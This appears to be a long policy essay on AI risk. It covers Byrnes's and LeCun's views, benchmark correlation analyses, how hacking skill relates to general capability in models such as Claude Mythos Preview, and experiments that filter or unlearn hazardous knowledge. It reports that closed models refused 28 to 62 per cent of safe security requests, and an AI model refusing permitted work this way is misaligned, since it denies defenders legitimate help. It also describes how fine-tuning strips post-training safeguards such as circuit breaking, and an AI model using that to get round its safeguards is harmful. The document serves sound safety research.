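Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, is more worried about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. The smaller part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits for drives such as hunger, curiosity and concern for other people. A brain-like AI would build a model of the world from experience, use it to plan, and keep learning as it acted. In place of inborn drives, it would have a reward function written by its programmers. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that would make the system care about people.

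Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models get most of their ability from imitating people who have already worked things out, whereas humans invented language, science and industry with no one to copy. He expects that some undiscovered learning algorithm could do the same, and that a small team might get from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence with little hardware and little warning. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible and can run on about 20 watts, but not that anyone is close to finding it or that language models can't reach the same abilities another way.

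LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for most of the period since 2013, agrees with Byrnes about the missing idea but is much less afraid of it. He has often argued that a language model is bound to go wrong because it produces text one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is

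P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each piece of an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be entirely correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors go uncorrected, and newer models often notice and correct their mistakes. LeCun also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the data used to train a large language model in early 2024. This suggests that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, but people born blind receive far less data than sighted people and reason just as well.

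In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a system that learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next in abstract terms rather than in full detail. The system would test possible actions in this model, choose the ones with the lowest expected cost, and remember what it learned. LeCun thinks engineers could keep it safe by fixing some of the costs in the design. Byrnes replied in 2023 that this was very close to the design he feared, and that LeCun had not explained which costs would produce kindness towards people. They expect similar components but disagree about whether the resulting system would be dangerous.

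### Writing a rule for an unknown design

Byrnes has guessed that a brain-like AI could run on about 10^14 operations a second, a speed that a single modern chip can reach. If it needed 20 years of learning at that speed, as a person does, its training would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, even if the work were split across many chips to finish sooner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require that training run to be monitored but would not ban it, because the ban starts at 10^24 operations. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would not cover it. If the system learned six or seven times more efficiently than a person, it would also fall below the treaty's monitoring threshold. Both proposals would still restrict the large models that, on this view, are not the main danger.

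Legislators could not ban the algorithm by name because nobody knows what it is. They could try to ban its expected components, but engineers already use world models in robotics and self-driving cars, and customers would like assistants that learn on the job. They could ban any system with certain abilities, but inspectors might discover those abilities only after someone had built it. The draft treaty allows other approaches to be added later, but someone would have to choose them, a job much like the one Yampolskiy wanted to give his review boards. Some proposed bans would also stop researchers from publishing certain algorithms.

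Byrnes would prefer neuroscientists to work out the brain's inborn drives before its learning algorithm, because the drives might show how to give an AI something like compassion. This is a fairly clear example of a separable branch of research, but the branch is in neuroscience, and separating it depends on researchers agreeing about which discoveries belong to which part of the brain. LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that the design is unknown, and has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating transatlantic jet flights in 1925.

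### What researchers think, and what models have done

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to control such systems fully.

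Two researchers could agree about what has happened in AI and still give opposite answers to the AAAI question, because the phrase "current AI approaches" is open to interpretation. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test whether AI could work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved only about 5 per cent of them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached about 76 per cent under the test's standard spending limit. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Researchers could call this a new idea if they take scaling to mean more pretraining, or more of the same if they take it to mean any development of large neural networks.

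General models have continued to improve at unfamiliar puzzles, mathematics and programming up to the autumn of 2026, mostly by building on the same approach, as far as their makers have disclosed. This is evidence against confident claims that language models cannot plan or recover from errors. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's main claim, because a model can solve very hard problems and still be unable to keep learning for years without human guidance. The weights of commercial models generally stay fixed during use, so a model loses what it learns on one job unless software saves it as notes.

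Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. In a survey only a year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060. Expertise in training neural networks does not seem to give researchers a stable view of where that training will lead.

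The AAAI question is also about AGI, but a catastrophe may not require AGI. A respondent could think that language models will never match a scientist's originality and still expect them to help a novice make a known pathogen or break into a power company. The main danger of losing control might turn out to come from an undiscovered design, but OpenAI's warning about Astra is already a reason to worry about hacking with the models that companies have now.

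## Whether dangerous skills rise with general ability in released models

OpenAI's warning about Astra concerned a single model. Researchers have also compared dozens of released models on many tests and found that the models that do best at ordinary work mostly know more about weapons and hacking too. It is much harder to tell from these comparisons whether a developer could have kept the skills apart.

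### How researchers get one score from many tests

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, called the *first principal component*. If all the weights are positive, a model that does well on every benchmark gets a high total, and researchers treat that total as a measure of general capability.

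Suppose there are three tests, in coding, mathematics and law, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. After rescaling, each test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. The three tests are interchangeable, so they get equal weights. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.6

The 6 appears because each of the three pairs counts twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or 87 per cent, of the variance. The other 13 per cent comes from differences in models' relative strengths, such as when a model is better at law than one would expect from its coding ability.

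For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, and it doesn't explain why the scores move together.

### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this method to test their suspicion that some AI safety benchmarks mainly measured general capability. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance. They used this component to give each model a capabilities score, then measured how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking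 on each safety benchmark.

One of the safety benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions stand in for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher mark meant a safer model. Correct answers on WMDP therefore lowered a model's score.

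| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The minus signs come from the reversed scoring. Models with greater general ability, or trained with more computing power, also had more hazardous knowledge.

These correlations are about what we would expect from three ordinary benchmarks. When the first component explains 70.8 per cent of the variance, a typical test in the set correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The method doesn't produce high correlations for every measure. One measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy itself. More capable models also tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break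 its own rules.

WMDP is a limited measure of danger. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, call it primarily a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge, and picking the right answer from a list doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack. Ren and colleagues compared models as released, so their correlations can't show how the other scores would have changed if a developer had left the hazardous biology out of the training data.

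### One general ability or many

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They studied 77 base models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. Across eight benchmarks, the first component held nearly 80 per cent of the variance. Within each family it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power:

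S ≈ θ log C + ν

Here S is a model's score on the component, C is the computing power used to train it, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Within a family, each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds the same amount to the score, but some families gain more than others. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from simple tests and weaker models' results, and programming skill mattered most in that prediction. This is evidence that agents' abilities, which matter for both hacking and loss of control, develop from ordinary ones.

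But the top three components together accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance, and the third mainly reflected programming ability. The sample included models such as StarCoder, which its developers trained specifically on code. If developers can make a model unusually good at programming for its general level, they might be able to make one unusually bad at something else.

A more recent analysis suggests that models' skills may be becoming less correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people taking mental tests. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92 per cent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun training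 models to reason at length.

If developers' choices caused that fall, it would support the idea of a separable branch, because models would be gaining skills separately. However, the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Some of the tests had also become easy for the leading models by then. When nearly every model scores above 90 per cent, a few badly worded questions can change their ranking, which lowers the correlations.

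Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared a wider range of tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index scores models on a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a programming test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on a second mathematics test would.

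Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general component, which explained about half the variance in this dataset. The second component was weak and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agents that write code.

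The same analysis gives two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it also improves the dangerous skills. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but companies do that work for all of them because customers want them all. Developers could then restrict hacking with little loss, by skipping that part of the work. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

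### Why skills that rise together may still be separable

Two skills can rise together without one depending on the other. In a school, scores in French and algebra rise together because older pupils do better at both, but the school could stop teaching French without harming anyone's algebra. Newer AI models similarly tend to do better at many skills, because their developers have usually trained them with more computing power, more data and better methods. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are higher for this reason, especially for benchmarks that cover models released years apart. Developers also train on much of the same internet text, so their models pick up many of the same facts.

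A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two skills would move together if some third quantity were the same for every model. In an invented example, hacking and coding have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with computing power. The partial correlation is

(0.9 − 0.85 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.1775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.64

Among models with equal computing power, those better at programming would still tend to be better at hacking, but the correlation would be much weaker. If the original correlation had been 0.72 instead of 0.9, almost no correlation would have remained. Epoch AI's median correlation is 0.73, so computing power alone could produce a correlation of about that size if it affected every test as strongly as in this example.

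Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment with real scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that the model's size (its number of weights) would predict. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from scale, because the computing power used to train a model also depends on how much text it is trained on.

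The number of factors also depends on the statistical method. A standard analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes model size into account, produced two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns suggests that the single dominant factor mostly reflected model size. But another version, which left out size and changed only the scale of the scores, gave nearly the same split, so the dominant factor may be due more to the choice of scale than to model size.

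Subtracting computing power at all can also be a mistake. If more computing power improves one underlying ability, and that ability improves both coding and hacking, then computing power is part of what connects the two skills. Subtracting it would make them look more separable than they are.

Even from a partial correlation of 0.64, a legislator could not tell what happens to coding ability when a developer deliberately limits a model's hacking ability. Finding out requires an experiment, such as one that varies the code in a model's training data. Commercial developers rarely publish such experiments on their best models, but in 2026 Anthropic released a series of models whose hacking skills differed more than their general abilities did.

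### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had been tracking such skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

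The second kind is a simulated attack on a company's whole network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that its performance against a well-defended one was still unknown. Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on an industrial site, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

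Other tests showed a larger jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on benchmarks of *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On one benchmark of 898 flaws that software makers had already fixed, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within the time limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

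General improvement can produce a tenfold jump that looks like the result of special training. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 3 per cent of its attempts, while one that is right 96 per cent of the time will finish about 27 per cent. Real models can often retry a failed step, but AISI's results show a similar pattern. The average number of completed steps rose by about two fifths, and the number of complete attacks rose from none to three.

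Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, so the results apply mainly to that skill.

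It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded, and the total in May 2026 was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered participating organisations up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more mainly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

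The model's lead over the cyber trend also doesn't show where the skill came from. If its general capability were seven months ahead of trend too, its hacking would be no better than expected. The useful comparison is with the cyber scores of other models with equal general capability.

### Two accounts of where the skill came from

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and explains its hacking skill as a by-product of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is plausible, because a programmer who understands exactly how software works can also see how it might fail, and an agent that keeps trying after an error will get through more steps of an attack.

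A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning. Cyberattacks would suit this method well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, which is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of freely available software to practise on. Anthropic already had systems for training coding agents, and it could have adapted the hacking tests it had built for its safety assessments. Mythos Preview also improved much more at hacking than at most other things, and such uneven progress often follows targeted training. But this is all inference from outside the company, and while it shows that direct training would have been easy and effective, it doesn't show that Anthropic did it.

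Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and describes it as "a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks". It was still better at those tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8 too. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, the improvement is evidence that hacking skill can come from general progress.

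The comparison with Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, is less favourable to Anthropic's explanation. The AI commentator thezvi quotes the company in *Claude Opus 5* as saying that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and sometimes ahead. Quartz reports that in Anthropic's security test, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4 per cent of the time and Mythos 5 80 per cent. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. Opus 5's skill at finding flaws seems to have kept pace with its general ability, but its skill at exploiting them did not.

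SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says this difference is deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That suggests Mythos 5 did get such training, since otherwise leaving it out of Opus 5 would not explain the difference. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, so the earlier model may have had some of the same training. The difference could also arise because Mythos 5 is a larger model with an advantage that ordinary benchmarks miss, or because its coding practice included harder problems that happened to help with exploits. The counts of 4 and 13 are also small and come from a single test.

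Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview by about a week, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. ITPro reports that Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal in cyber skill. A separable branch would produce this result. But without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way, we can't tell how much the efforts reduced its cyber skill or how they affected its programming ability.

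These models make it likely that neither account is right about all of hacking. General training seems to give a model most of its ability to find flaws. Developing exploits probably depends more on something beyond general training, and the simplest explanation is direct training.

### What would decide the question

Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing a list of the tasks it used in reinforcement learning, with the share of training spent on each. The list would have to include borderline cases, such as repairing a security flaw, which the company might record as ordinary programming even though it could teach a model a lot about attacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data, so the company probably has the necessary records.

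Test scores from different points in training would also help. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, from the much stronger version that Anthropic released in April. If coding and reasoning improved just as sharply between the two versions, the by-product account would be much more plausible. If exploit scores rose while coding and reasoning barely changed, direct training would be the more likely cause.

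An experiment could give stronger evidence than records. Anthropic, or a government institute with its help, could make two copies of a partly trained model. They would train the first on coding, reasoning and long computer tasks, with all security work removed, and use the same amount of computing power to train the second on a mixture that included security tasks. If exploit skill is a by-product of general ability, the two copies should score about the same on exploit tests. If direct training matters, the second should score much higher on those tests, while both write ordinary software about equally well. The experimenters should repeat this at several model sizes, because a small model may lack the general skill needed to learn from security training. They would also have to secure the second copy carefully, as it might be as dangerous as the model that prompted the debate.

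Outside researchers could instead train an open-weight model on cyberattacks and see whether it reached the level of Mythos Preview. Success would show that a developer can get the skill this way, which would be worrying in itself. It would not show that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview this way, or rule out reaching the same level through general training.

### What each account implies for restricting cyber skill

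If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, a ban on cyber training would achieve little. A government that wanted models to be worse at hacking would have to limit their coding, reasoning or autonomy, which most customers pay for. The alternative is to leave the skill in the model and control its use. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, a companion to Mythos 5. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on most work, but only about as well as Opus 4.8 where its safety filters take effect.

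Saebo and colleagues gave ten models 430 security tasks, each at three stages: explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it exists, and building an exploit. Experts judged how close each demonstration would bring an attacker to a usable attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks. A rule that made closed models refuse risky requests would therefore take help away from defenders, while attackers could still use the open models.

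If exploit skill depends on direct training, a developer could leave that training out and lose much less. Among the released models, this is the closest example of a dangerous skill that could be restricted separately, and Opus 5 suggests that a company can do so and still sell a leading product. But the restriction would also be easier to get around, because anyone with a good open-weight coding model could add the missing training, and might need far less computing power than it took to build the model. A law would have to cover these smaller training runs, and inspectors would have to distinguish training in attacks from training in debugging.

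Even then, defenders would lose a way to screen out false alarms. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, because building a working attack confirms that a flaw is real. Without that skill, a model might find just as many suspected flaws, but people would have to spend more time checking which ones matter.

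## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from language models

Researchers can test a restriction by training two versions of the same model, one with the restriction and one without, and comparing them on the dangerous subject and on the subjects they want to keep. Most experiments so far have used small models and tried to remove knowledge of biology or medicine. They are the best evidence that some dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest of what a model learns, though the evidence for hacking knowledge is much weaker.

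### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on almost no text about biological threats would stay ignorant of them. The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of documents had too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small model trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then estimate whether each flagged document was hazardous. It would keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs, for example, even though the notice mentions pathogens.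 Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak version of this filter. Both dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total, from the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, the strong version still dropped every flagged document, about 9 per cent, while the weak version used the classifier and dropped about 5 per cent.

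The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the biology questions in WMDP when they had to answer without seeing the options. The effect was smaller on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because models learn general tricks for choosing between listed answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in common sense, language or school subjects other than biology. This is good evidence that filtering does not harm distant subjects, but most of the collateral loss should be in harmless biology, which this result does not cover. The unfiltered model was also a weak baseline, since it answered only about half of the WMDP questions correctly and guessing would give a quarter.

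The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. After 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model starts to deal with a forbidden subject. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but this had no such effect on the filtered models.

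O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Obtaining the real material would be a serious obstacle for a novice working alone, but a much smaller one for a government laboratory.

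### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is about the forbidden subject. Models can learn from stray passages. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, which let them remove a few words and keep the rest.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability that a filter could remove. Medicine also has published exams that can be used to test the models. But it is a large subject with a lot of its own vocabulary. The biology needed for a weapon is a small part of a science that developers want to keep, so it may be harder to remove without losing useful knowledge too.

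Labelling the tokens was the difficult part, because the same word can belong to different subjects. "Virus" might refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Another language model described these features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these 600 features. It also counted if it activated one of them, even weakly, and was next to a token already labelled medical. They applied this second rule repeatedly until no more tokens qualified, so in "insert the catheter" the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase.

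Labeling all the training data this way would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. They then tried two ways to filter. In *loss masking*, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces each one in the input.

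Removal had the larger effect. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, and that trend applies to single subjects, removal sets a model back about eight years and document filtering about three.

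Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This is encouraging because larger models cause the most concern.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct than the ordinary model's. Some answers were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word over and over. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate test with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

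These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical. A large enough model will still learn most other subjects from the remaining text, but it will perform somewhat worse in all of them.

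Restoring the medical knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for their document filter. Document filtering may therefore be less durable than their result suggests, although they studied a different subject, compared the filter with a different safeguard and measured recovery differently.

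### Putting knowledge in removable modules

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but each additional combination of subjects would need its own expensive training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get all the combinations from one run.

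A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of weights that does much of the work of storing knowledge. GRAM leaves this core block in place and adds several small modules beside it, one for each restricted subject. Training then works as follows:

1. The developer labels each batch of training text either as general or as belonging to one restricted subject.
2. When the model trains on a restricted batch, such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. Training always adjusts the module. It adjusts the core only part of the time, so most of what is special to virology ends up in the module.
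3. When the model trains on a general batch, training adjusts the core. Occasionally it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
4. After training, the developer switches off the modules for any subjects that a user should not have.

The output of each layer is the sum

output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

where mᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations.

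Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on that subject equally accurately. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.6 means the model predicts the text only as well as the ordinary one did 60 per cent of the way through training. These scores cannot be compared with Rathi and Radford's 1/7000, which comes from training ordinary models of different sizes.

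The first test of GRAM used children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters. GRAM scored 0.95 on the retained story topics, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one of the removed topics, stories about a deadline, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The drop is modest because predicting a children's story mostly requires ordinary English, which the model learns from the other topics.

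The next test used an 800-million-parameter model and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language. GRAM matched filtering on both the removed and the kept subjects. Supporting five combinations took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. A simpler method, which trains the model on general text only and then trains a small add-on for each restricted subject, did nearly as well. But that model generally got worse when several add-ons were active at once, while GRAM's modules worked together.

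GRAM had a clear advantage when half of the training data had no labels, which is closer to what a developer would face. Scores on the removed subjects were lower with GRAM (0.60) than with filtering (0.85). A filter lets unlabelled virology through, and the model learns it. Roland and colleagues think that once a GRAM module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled virology.

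Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models without a given subject fell further behind ordinary models on that subject, but their general performance stayed close to normal. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at each size. But they trained only once at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score on virology, the subject they kept in this test, did not fit the trend at 5 billion parameters. They attribute this to their settings.

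The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a filtered model, but the test was mild because the researchers fine-tuned with about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, and they have not tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot or agent.

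GRAM would suit access tiers well. A company could keep the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, and could delete it before publishing the weights. The cybersecurity result is less useful than it sounds, because the module learned from security research papers while the core still learned from ordinary code. Switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but the model may still be able to break into a computer.

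### Unlearning after training

Filtering and GRAM require the developer to decide before training what to remove. Unlearning works on a finished model, so it takes much less compute and can address a danger that nobody noticed before training. One leading method, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity, while activity on other text stays much the same.

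In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) applied RMU to five models and measured its effect on WMDP biology questions and on harmless questions about virology, general biology and subjects outside science. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Harmless questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.6 → 28.0 | 63.9 → 56.0 |
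| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8 → 33.5 | 75.8 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.2 → 22.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.8 → 37.0 | 71.9 → 51.6 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 52.0 |

RMU removed much more hazardous than harmless knowledge from the Qwen models. In the other two models, it also lowered scores on the harmless questions by about 20 points. Training the models to refuse lowered those scores more than RMU did in every model except Phi-4. After refusal training, the largest Qwen model answered almost no hazardous questions, but its harmless score fell to 47.9.

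Multiple-choice scores can also make unlearning look safer than it is. Lee and colleagues removed the options and had the largest Qwen model write its own answers. After RMU, it answered only 8.4 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly and nearly all the rest incorrectly. But an incorrect answer can still contain useful details, and at least one of three judge models found such details in 13.8 per cent of the answers, down from 45 per cent before unlearning.

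In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) looked more closely at harmless uses of the same idea. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned four models on both halves of each pair, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Their main score is the model's helpfulness on harmless questions minus its harmfulness on harmful ones. For Llama 3.1, the best unlearning method, RMU, scored 0.31, while a version fine-tuned only on the harmless examples scored 0.62. The model that learned the harmful material and then had it removed was both more harmful and less helpful than the one that was never taught it. The pairs cover moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation but leave out subjects like bioterrorism, where harmful and harmless knowledge could overlap more or less.

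### Why unlearning damages other knowledge and wears off

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why removing dangerous knowledge also damages harmless knowledge. Dangerous and legitimate work use the same technical language. The network's early and middle layers represent the two similarly, and the representations diverge mainly in the later layers. Finally, a network stores far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Changing weights to weaken one concept can therefore weaken others that share those weights.

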